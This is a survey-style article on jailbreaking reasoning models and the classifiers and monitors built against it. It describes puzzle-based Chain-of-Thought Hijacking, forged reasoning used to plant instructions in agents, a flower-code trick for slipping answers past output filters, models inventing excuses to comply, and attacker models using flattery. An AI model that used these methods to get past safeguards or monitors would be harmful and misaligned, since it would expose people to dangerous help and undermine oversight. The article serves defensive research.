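In most cases, a forbidden token is also not enough for an attacker to cause harm. The bookshop assistant is an exception because its secret is the name of a murderer, so a single mention of the doctor in its reasoning reveals it. An attacker seeking instructions for a toxin would need many correct details in the right order, and the reasoning may name the toxin only to explain why the model must refuse. The bound measures the chance that something forbidden appears, not whether it is enough to act on.

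### Which attackers benefit

Wu and colleagues similarly caution that their results matter more for some attacks than for others. Someone who injects instructions into a document usually wants to control the final output, so stray text in the reasoning is of little use to them. Someone trying to extract a password benefits if the password appears anywhere they can read. For harmful requests, exposed reasoning is a serious problem if it contains detailed instructions. The steepest decline in the study, for prompt injection, is therefore the least worrying of the three.

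Exposed reasoning might still help with prompt injection, because an attacker who could see how a model recognised an injected instruction might disguise the next one better. Wu and colleagues did not measure this effect, since they used fixed prompts and did not let anyone revise them after reading the reasoning. They acknowledge that attacks designed for the purpose might do more damage.

Instructions alone do not keep private data out of a model's reasoning, so hiding the reasoning still matters. Green and colleagues told eight models to replace private details in their reasoning with placeholders. Seven did so in about 1% of cases or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of the reasoning included real private data. This was usually simple recall, as when a model asked for a user's age wrote it down before considering whether to share it.

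The problem was still there more than a year later. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave open models invented personal records and a rule against sharing other people's data, in settings such as a hospital portal and a tax office. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected data in the reasoning alone. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

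Editing the reasoning works better, but it reduces the model's usefulness or general ability. When Green and colleagues replaced private details after the model had finished reasoning and before it answered, the privacy of the answers improved by about 3 percentage points and their usefulness fell by about 8. Li and colleagues instead adjusted models' internal activations towards those associated with safe text. In one small model, this cut the number of severely unsafe pieces of reasoning from 237 to 54 on 2,000 prompts. That model lost more general ability than the best of the three models they adjusted.

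Cleaned-up reasoning may also tell a monitor less, which was OpenAI's reason for leaving o1's reasoning untrained.

### Where hiding fails

Wu and colleagues describe two cases in which an attacker can succeed even when the reasoning is hidden. One is tool use. In the simulation described earlier, Phi-4-reasoning made more unsafe tool calls when it had more tokens to reason with, even though hiding the reasoning was supposed to make it safer.

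The other case is extraction, which Gray Swan tested in a competition to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues report that both models revealed it at least ten times within fewer than 8,000 attempts, or at least once per 800 attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a person who made 500 would have about a 46% chance or better of succeeding at least once. Participants had to get the model to output the text, whereas in 2026 other researchers recovered hidden reasoning from encrypted reasoning blocks.

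Open models are easier to prompt into revealing their reasoning. Green and colleagues added a simple request for the model to repeat its reasoning, and compared the results with a similar attack on the model's instructions. In 24.7% of cases on average, the reasoning revealed at least one private detail that the other attack had missed. The tests did not include any commercial provider's defences, so the figure is a poor guide to hosted services.

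A model can reveal its reasoning without an attacker if it loses track of where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a user's age, then started reasoning again in the visible answer and mentioned that the user was 41. Green and colleagues found signs of reasoning in 5.55% of answers on average, and in 6.0% of DeepSeek-R1's.

A refusal can also reveal what the hidden reasoning concluded. Otroshi Shahreza had users ask whether another person in the records had a mental health diagnosis. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who did not. For most of the other people without one, it answered "no". The model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so a user who had thought the chances were even could raise that estimate to 75% after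 a refusal. Hiding the reasoning does not prevent this, because the information is in the visible reply. To prevent it, the model would have to refuse such questions whatever the record contained.

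## October 2025 to November 2026: attacks that work without seeing the reasoning

Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2025, needs very little information about the target's reasoning. The attacker gives the model a long, harmless puzzle, such as a Sudoku, followed by a harmful request with a cue to give a final answer. The model spends most of its reasoning on the puzzle and becomes much less likely to refuse. Zaremba and colleagues had already suggested in January that an attacker could use up a model's time with a distracting problem.

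Suppose a customer gives the bookshop assistant a difficult seating puzzle for a dinner party and asks in the last line who committed the murder in her novel. The assistant would refuse if she asked only that, but after several pages of working out who sits next to whom, it may answer.

A separate language model writes the attack prompts and revises them after each attempt. Its feedback is whether the target refused and how long the target's chain of thought was, so it doesn't need to read the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues describe the same two signals for all four of their main commercial targets. Providers could stop reporting the length of hidden reasoning, but the attacker would still see the refusals.

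The researchers tested the attack on the first 100 requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and compared it with three earlier attacks on reasoning models. H-CoT imitates the target's reasoning. Mousetrap puts the request through a series of transformations. AutoRAN uses a model with weak safeguards to simulate the target's reasoning, then refines the prompt using any reasoning that the target's refusals reveal. The table shows attack success rates.

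| Attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | Grok 3 mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousetrap | 44% | 25% | 60% | 22% |
| H-CoT | 60% | 65% | 66% | 11% |
| AutoRAN | 69% | 47% | 61% | 5% |
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | 99% | 94% | 100% | 94% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, including its own, so the figures in its column may be slightly less reliable than the others. All the figures are rates per request, measured after the attacking model had refined its prompts. They don't show how many refusals came before each success, which a provider that bans accounts would want to know.

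All four target models are now out of date. Before publishing, Zhao and colleagues gave their prompts and code to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and several of the companies began evaluating fixes. No retest on the companies' current models appears to have been published. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) includes the attack among its comparisons, but it is about planting backdoors in models, so it would not show how well today's hosted services resist the attack.

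### How a refusal might fade

Zhao and colleagues explain their results by a process they call refusal dilution. Their explanation builds on earlier work on chat models, which found that a single pattern in a model's internal activations largely controls whether it refuses. Researchers find the pattern by subtraction:

*v* = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

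This list of numbers, *v*, is called the refusal direction. If *h* is the model's activation at the last token of the input, the strength of the refusal signal is

*R* = *h* · *v*,

with *v* scaled to length 1. A high *R* means that the model's internal state resembles its usual state when it meets a harmful request.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model. Removing the refusal direction raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 11% to 91%. Adding the direction during harmless requests lowered the share it answered from 94% to 1%. As the researchers increased the puzzle reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, *R* for harmful requests fell in the model's later layers. gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern.

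The proposed cause is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. Attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for others. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens and each gets ten times the weight of an ordinary token. The request receives about 53% of the attention (200/380) among 180 ordinary tokens, but only about 2% among 9,980. A real model can give important words far more weight than this, so this dilution is not inevitable. In Qwen3-14B, however, attention did shift from the harmful words towards the puzzle as the reasoning grew. Memory limits restricted these measurements to between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens.

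A model computes its attention in many separate units called heads. When Zhao and colleagues switched off 60 heads that followed this pattern, the refusal signal for harmful requests became hard to tell apart from the signal for harmless ones. Switching off randomly chosen heads had much less effect. This is good evidence that Qwen3-14B needs those heads to refuse, but weaker evidence that the attack succeeds by disrupting them. A more direct test would be to restore the signal during a successful attack and check whether the model refuses again.

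### What the written reasoning contributes

Whether a reasoning model refuses also depends on what it has written. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

| Activations | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed away from refusal | Original reasoning kept | 39% |
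| Pushed away from refusal | Reasoning deleted | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Model writes new reasoning | 94% |
| Left alone | New reasoning from the row above | 48% |

The model was harder to push into answering when it kept its original reasoning, so the objections in that reasoning seem to have helped it refuse. In the last row, the new reasoning alone was enough to make the model answer about half the requests. This suggests another way a puzzle could weaken a refusal, since a chain of thought about Sudoku contains few objections to the harmful request. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and did not check which sentences in its reasoning affected the result.

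Attention to harmful words is also an unreliable sign that a safety check is working. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 jailbreak attempts on Qwen3-8B, of which 42 succeeded. In the successful attempts, the model paid less attention to harmful words in the prompt, as dilution predicts, but more attention to harmful words in the reasoning, where a model carrying out a harmful task has to keep referring to that task.

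### Does the explanation apply to closed models?

Outsiders cannot examine the activations of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet, so they can only infer dilution from the models' behaviour. Some of the evidence supports this inference, since the attack works on both models and dilution appears in open models from two developers, including OpenAI, which also made o4-mini.

Disguise may also explain some of the success, much as it does when an attacker bundles a harmful task with harmless ones. In one published example aimed at GPT-5, the attacking model reworded the harmful subject in neutral language and made it part of the puzzle.

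The most relevant experiment on a closed model is inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues ran the attack on GPT-5-mini with 50 requests at each reasoning effort setting. It succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low and 34 (68%) at high, and these differences could easily be chance. More effort did not protect the model or make it clearly more vulnerable. The effort setting is also an imperfect test of dilution, because it doesn't directly control how much of the reasoning goes to the puzzle. An experiment that kept the wording of the harmful request the same and changed only the length of the puzzle would tell us more, and it would not need access to the model's internals.

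### Fewer successes, more detailed answers

Other evidence supports OpenAI's finding with o1 that reasoning protects models against jailbreaks. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The table shows how often each model responded helpfully to jailbreaks based on 520 harmful requests.

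| Attack | o1-preview | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 59.2% | 69.4% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| FFA | 18.2% | 26.4% | 90.2% | 98.0% |
| FlipAttack | 5.7% | 12.2% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| FicDetail | 99.4% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

The reasoning model resisted attacks better in the first two pairs, though often by only a few points. The same was true of the third pair, QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B, for three attacks but not for FFA, which succeeded on 68.2% of requests to QwQ and 7.8% to Qwen.

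FicDetail is Lu and colleagues' own attack. It asks for a story about a criminal and draws out technical detail over several turns, using only the model's answers. They designed it to test their other claim, that a jailbroken reasoning model gives more detailed help. In simplified form, their argument is that

expected harm = (chance that a jailbreak works) × (harm done by a successful answer).

If reasoning cuts an attack's chance of success from 60% to 40% but makes each successful answer one and a half times as harmful, the expected harm stays the same.

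The evidence that reasoning models give more harmful answers than non-reasoning models is mixed. Human volunteers judged o1-preview's answers more harmful and specific than GPT-4o's about 63% of the time, with draws counted as half a win. The split between QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B was almost even. On a standard five-point harm scale, GPT-4o's answers to FicDetail scored slightly higher than o1-preview's (4.75 versus 4.57).

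Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical proof that reasoning makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed. They assume that further reasoning can lead a model to reclassify safe content as dangerous but never the reverse, which comes close to assuming their conclusion. Some models quite often reclassify dangerous content as safe.

### Models that talk themselves into complying

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open-weight models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%, with no jailbreak in the prompt. A rating of 2 on a five-point harm scale counted as a failure, but this strict scoring cannot explain such a large change.

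In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, depending on the model, the reasoning contained an excuse that the user had never offered. For example, a model asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop might assume that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. In more than 85% of these self-jailbreaks, the model had already recognised in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% correctly, so the training had not removed their ability to identify harmful requests.

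To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach stopped one model, s1.1-7B, at an excuse in 102 cases and made it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences shifted the model's activations towards compliance and away from the perception of harm, while the rewritten sentences had almost no effect. Strengthening the perception of harm after an excuse brought refusals back. A restoration test of this kind would also help with refusal dilution.

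To fix this, Yong and Bach retrained the model with just 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies alongside its 1,000 examples of science and mathematics. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores on the reasoning tests. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model no longer acted on it. A reasoning monitor that looked only for excuses would therefore raise many false alarms.

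### How reasoning can both help and hurt

These results are compatible if the benefit of extra reasoning depends on how the model uses it. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to compare a request with a policy, and extra time helps it do this. A model trained only on mathematics may instead use the time to find a reason to comply. Fifty examples were apparently enough to change how s1.1-7B used its reasoning.

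This distinction casts doubt on one piece of evidence for dilution. Zhao and colleagues first varied the amount of reasoning in s1-32B without adding a puzzle. Harmful requests succeeded 27% of the time when they cut the reasoning to a placeholder, 51% at its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. They take this as evidence that refusals weaken as reasoning grows. But s1-32B is closely related to the s1.1 models that jailbreak themselves, so longer reasoning may just have given it more chances to justify complying.

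Safety training does not guarantee that a model will reason about the right part of the prompt. OpenAI was already using deliberative alignment when it built o4-mini, but the puzzle attack still succeeded on 94% of requests. Zaremba and colleagues proposed flagging unusually short reasoning, but this defence would miss the attack because the hijacked model reasons at length about something else.

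Reasoning does stop some attacks almost completely. Rivasseau told Anthropic that the easiest way to block his cipher attack was to keep reasoning switched on. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 became the first Anthropic model to return an error when a developer tried to switch reasoning off. Rivasseau does not know whether his report influenced the change, but he expects the attack to fail against most Claude models from that generation on.

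### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning also makes models better at attacking. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. The attackers planned their own approach to each of 70 harmful requests, mostly using flattery, claims of an educational purpose and hypothetical scenarios. They saw the targets' replies and did not need the targets' reasoning.

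Three models judged the replies: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3, which was also a target. An attack counted as successful only if the reply received the top harm score, which the researchers reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The headline success rate, 97.14%, means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It is not the chance that a particular attacker will break a particular model. The rates for each target, with four attackers trying, varied widely:

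| Target | Requests on which at least one attacker succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet complied with only two requests when Hagendorff and colleagues tested it with persuasion, but with 94 out of 100 when Chain-of-Thought Hijacking used long puzzles. The two tests used different requests, and Hagendorff and colleagues applied a stricter criterion for success. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, which suggests that a model can resist persuasion very well and still be vulnerable to a long puzzle.

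Hidden reasoning helped the attacker in this experiment because the target received its friendly questions but not the plan behind them. Qwen3 235B often revealed its tactics in its messages, and it succeeded on only 13% of requests, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1. The attackers' safety training also sometimes interfered with the attacks. After a successful jailbreak, DeepSeek-R1 often acknowledged what it had done and withdrew from the conversation on ethical grounds.

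The journal version, *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026), added a test with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which does not reason before answering. On a random selection of the requests, only 4 of 900 replies to V3 received the top harm score. The average harm score was 0.89, compared with 1.84 for R1 in the main experiment. Reasoning seems to explain much of the difference, although R1's training may also have changed other abilities.

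The same paper reports a simple defence. The researchers attached a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had sought or escalated towards harm. When R1 was the attacker, only 5 of 900 messages got a reply with the top score. The researchers did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse innocent users.

### Writing reasoning for a model that hides its own

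H-CoT left open whether an attacker could imitate a model's reasoning without having read any. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) comes close to answering this. In its attack, CoT Forgery, a language model writes false reasoning in the target's style, and the attacker includes it in a single ordinary message, with no revision after a refusal. The attack succeeded on more than 80% of StrongREJECT requests to o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, and on 17% to 52% of those to three GPT-5 models. Without the forgery, the success rate was 4% or lower for every model.

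The style of the false reasoning mattered much more than its content. Absurd justifications, such as that helping was allowed because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. But when the researchers had a model reword the false reasoning to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. An attacker with no idea how the target reasons would therefore probably do badly.

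Hiding the reasoning could help here if it kept the style secret, but the forging model needed only a few examples of the target's reasoning. As with H-CoT, summaries or a related open-weight model such as gpt-oss might provide examples that are similar enough.

Ye and colleagues traced the weakness to how models track who wrote what. Software labels each part of a conversation as the user's text, the model's reasoning and so on. The researchers trained a detector to predict a piece of text's label from gpt-oss-20b's activations. When they put genuine reasoning inside a user's message, the detector still assigned it an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning, the same as when the label was correct.

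The forgery also worked on agents, which never need to display their reasoning to the attacker. The researchers asked agents to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload a file of secrets. The instruction alone worked in at most 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%, depending on the model.

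### Practising on open models

Attackers can also develop prompts on a model whose reasoning and activations they can read. Lin and colleagues trained a program to choose among 17 ways of rewriting a prompt, and rewarded it when Qwen3-8B's attention shifted towards the pattern they had found in successful jailbreaks. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests to Qwen3-8B. When they sent the successful prompts to two commercial models, without using those models' reasoning, the prompts worked on 64.0% of requests to o4-mini and 71.3% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. H-CoT prompts transferred in the same way succeeded on 43.3% of requests to o4-mini and 44.7% to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

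The attention signal helped but wasn't essential. With a reward based on GPT-4's harm ratings instead, the attack still succeeded on 88% of requests to Qwen3-8B. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes another attack, which evolves its prompts over many rounds and can work without the target's reasoning. For OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, the researchers used the final answers because the reasoning was unavailable.

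Some attacks do depend on access that commercial providers withhold. The attack in *BrainwashedLLM* (Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav, 2026) requires the attacker to write directly into the start of the target's reasoning. The researchers trained a small model to produce harmful reasoning without objections, then had larger models continue from it. With five tries per request, success rose from 20% to 88% on Qwen3-32B and from 24% to 74% on Gemma-4-31B. The attacker never needs to see the target's output while preparing the attack. All four targets were open-weight models. The paper excludes models that hide their reasoning, such as OpenAI's o-series, because outsiders cannot insert text into their reasoning.

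## 2025 and 2026: classifiers and monitors around the model

Many of the attacks described so far had to get past only the model's own refusals. From 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI put much more work into separate systems that check a model's inputs and outputs. They concentrated on a few subjects, first weapons of mass destruction and later cyberattacks, so the protection is uneven. Davies said that, for one model, his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects.

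### From written rules to trained filters

In January 2025, Anthropic described its system in detail in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The system was designed to stop universal jailbreaks in particular. Like OpenAI, the researchers assumed that making a weapon takes help with many steps, and they added that a beginner cannot tell when the model is wrong.

The work starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. It includes permitted content so that the filters don't block everything that sounds like chemistry.

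A language model without refusal training then generates requests in every category on the list and answers to them. Anthropic translates and rewords this material and disguises some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the filters train on the same content in many forms. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training data from it.

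Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on this data. The input classifier reads the request and also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since the output classifier could not decode the answer.

After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, though the user may already have seen the beginning.

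Because a stop is final, one high estimate is enough to end an answer, and the training takes this into account. If *s*_*t* is the classifier's score after *t* tokens, the prediction that Anthropic trains is

(1 − ω) × *s*_*t* + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*_*t*),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, only the current score counts. By the end, only the highest score so far counts. Suppose the scores after three sentences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. The answer stops after the second sentence, however reassuring the third would have been.

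### Two months of attacks and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that answered without a long chain of thought. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 participated actively. Over two months, the participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. The reward was up to $15,000.

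None of the 113 reports the red-teamers submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers about as detailed as the unguarded model's, the most successful red-teamer had answers to six questions across all of that person's reports.

In many of the best reports, red-teamers exploited the grading more than the filters. Some reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, and others got very long answers that scored points through their length. One report seemed to show success on all ten questions, but this was because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

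The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Its robustness is therefore weak evidence of how robust a filter that customers would tolerate could be.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against different combinations of defences.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
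| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate without any defence is low, probably because many red-teamers changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. Refusal training stopped very few of the prompts that could work, while the input classifier stopped most of them.

Anthropic then built a cheaper version with a longer list of permitted content. According to the company's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with this version of the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance, though the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost.

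Unlike those 10,000 prompts, human attackers can adapt to a defence. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the task. The system held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. The most successful methods were familiar, including ciphers, role play and harmless substitutes for the names of dangerous chemicals.

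Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. That is a fair point about chemistry, but an attacker can often test malicious code in minutes. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally update them after finding a weakness.

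Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues' reply, in effect, is that an attacker is unlikely to get through every step of a long process. Based on their best red-teamer's record, they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

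This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. It fits a beginner who needs help with every step. A trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs only one answer, so Willison's objection still applies to that attacker.

### Judging the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that further testing found could get past the separate classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and leaves the model to reassemble them, so the request never reaches the input classifier in one piece. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, and the output classifier cannot recognise it without access to the user's request.

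The second kind of attack could work on the bookshop assistant. A customer sends it a list that pairs each guest in the murder mystery with a flower, then asks which flower belongs in the final chapter. The assistant replies, "The tulip." Only someone who also has the list can tell that the tulip stands for the doctor.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, using the request as context. The strictest theoretical result on filters also no longer applies to the system, because it covers only filters that see the answer alone.

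Disguises like these make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance even less.

To compare the designs, they again paid people to try to get past them and obtain answers to eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The separate classifiers let through 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier let through 2 in 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate was about half as high, but with so few jailbreaks, the difference could be due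 to chance. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four high-risk jailbreaks on average, and two or fewer about one time in five.

The time needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to jailbreak. Four of the jailbreaks against the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

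### Cheap screening for all traffic

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm triggers a check by the larger one, not a refusal.

The saving is easy to work out. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs about a third of a unit, and about 10% of exchanges go on to the second stage. The average cost is then

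1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. To save much more, Anthropic had to make the first stage cheaper still.

It did this with a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations. The model computes these numbers anyway as it writes, so the probe only has to combine them:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the list of activations for the current token, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

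Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is harder, because the training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two of the bookshop assistant's replies open with the same description of the country house, and only one goes on to name the murderer. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful, even though it is harmless.

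Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They then weighted each position in proportion to *e*^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3, so training depends mostly on the passages with the highest scores and little on harmless openings.

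In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the large classifier. If the probe uses almost no compute, average compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. For exchanges that reach the classifier, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

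The combination worked better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. If two filters each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both, but the second filter adds nothing if it misses the same attacks as the first. OpenAI applies the same principle in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that they are less likely to fail together.

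The table compares the four designs. The cost column covers only the safeguards and sets the separate classifiers at 100%.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
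| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain for any single design, but the three newer ones together let through 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. The guarded models, the questions and the payments also changed, so the classifiers may not account for all of the improvement.

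Anthropic claims that the final system refused 87% fewer harmless queries, measured against the 0.38% from the original study. The final system refused about a third fewer than the separate classifiers in the table, but slightly more than the two designs before it.

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants had also found none for the two-stage cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The failure of paid red-teamers to find a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't guarantee that better-equipped ones will fail too.

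Other developers have also adopted probes. OpenAI added activation classifiers to its safeguards with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers their use with Google's models. The probe described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) enforces one fixed policy on one model, so a developer has to train another for each new policy or model. Its training labels came from an AI judge, and the researchers excluded unlabelled passages from both training and evaluation. If those were the doubtful passages, the probe's measured accuracy would be too high.

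### Which safeguards read the hidden reasoning

Providers can still read the reasoning they hide from users, but they have disclosed only part of how they use this access.

OpenAI is the most explicit about monitoring reasoning, but it mainly discusses misbehaviour by the model itself. Its reasoning monitor on GPT-6 Astra can stop a task automatically, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI applies similar monitoring to Astra's agentic work inside the company, including during training and evaluation.

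This monitor's coverage depends on the product. OpenAI does not run it on Astra in one of its older developer interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the newer interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation, because nothing links one request to the next.

OpenAI describes Astra's misuse monitor, which looks for malicious users, as covering "prompts and generations", without specifying whether generations include the hidden reasoning.

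Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's classifiers as judging the model's outputs in the context of the request, but they also do not specify whether an output includes the chain of thought before the answer. The probe may benefit from the reasoning either way, because the model's activations while it writes an answer depend on the preceding text and could reflect what the model concluded in its reasoning.

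Research on probes does not settle the question for Google, because a probe can work without a second model reading any hidden or visible text.

Reasoning monitors are imperfect, because they can overlook warning signs and a model may not write down everything that matters.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

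Two prompting-based defences let through as few as 1% of a standard set of prompt injections, but both let through more than 95% of adaptive injections, which are written to beat a particular defence. A model trained to resist injections let through 2% of the standard set and 96% of the adaptive ones. Circuit breakers had already failed against attackers who could alter the model's internal numbers, and they also failed every time against an attack that used written prompts.

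Four of the 12 defences were detectors, the type most similar to the classifiers in this section. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues concluded that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers but limited, and that adding more of them does not solve the problem.

People did even better than the automated methods. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

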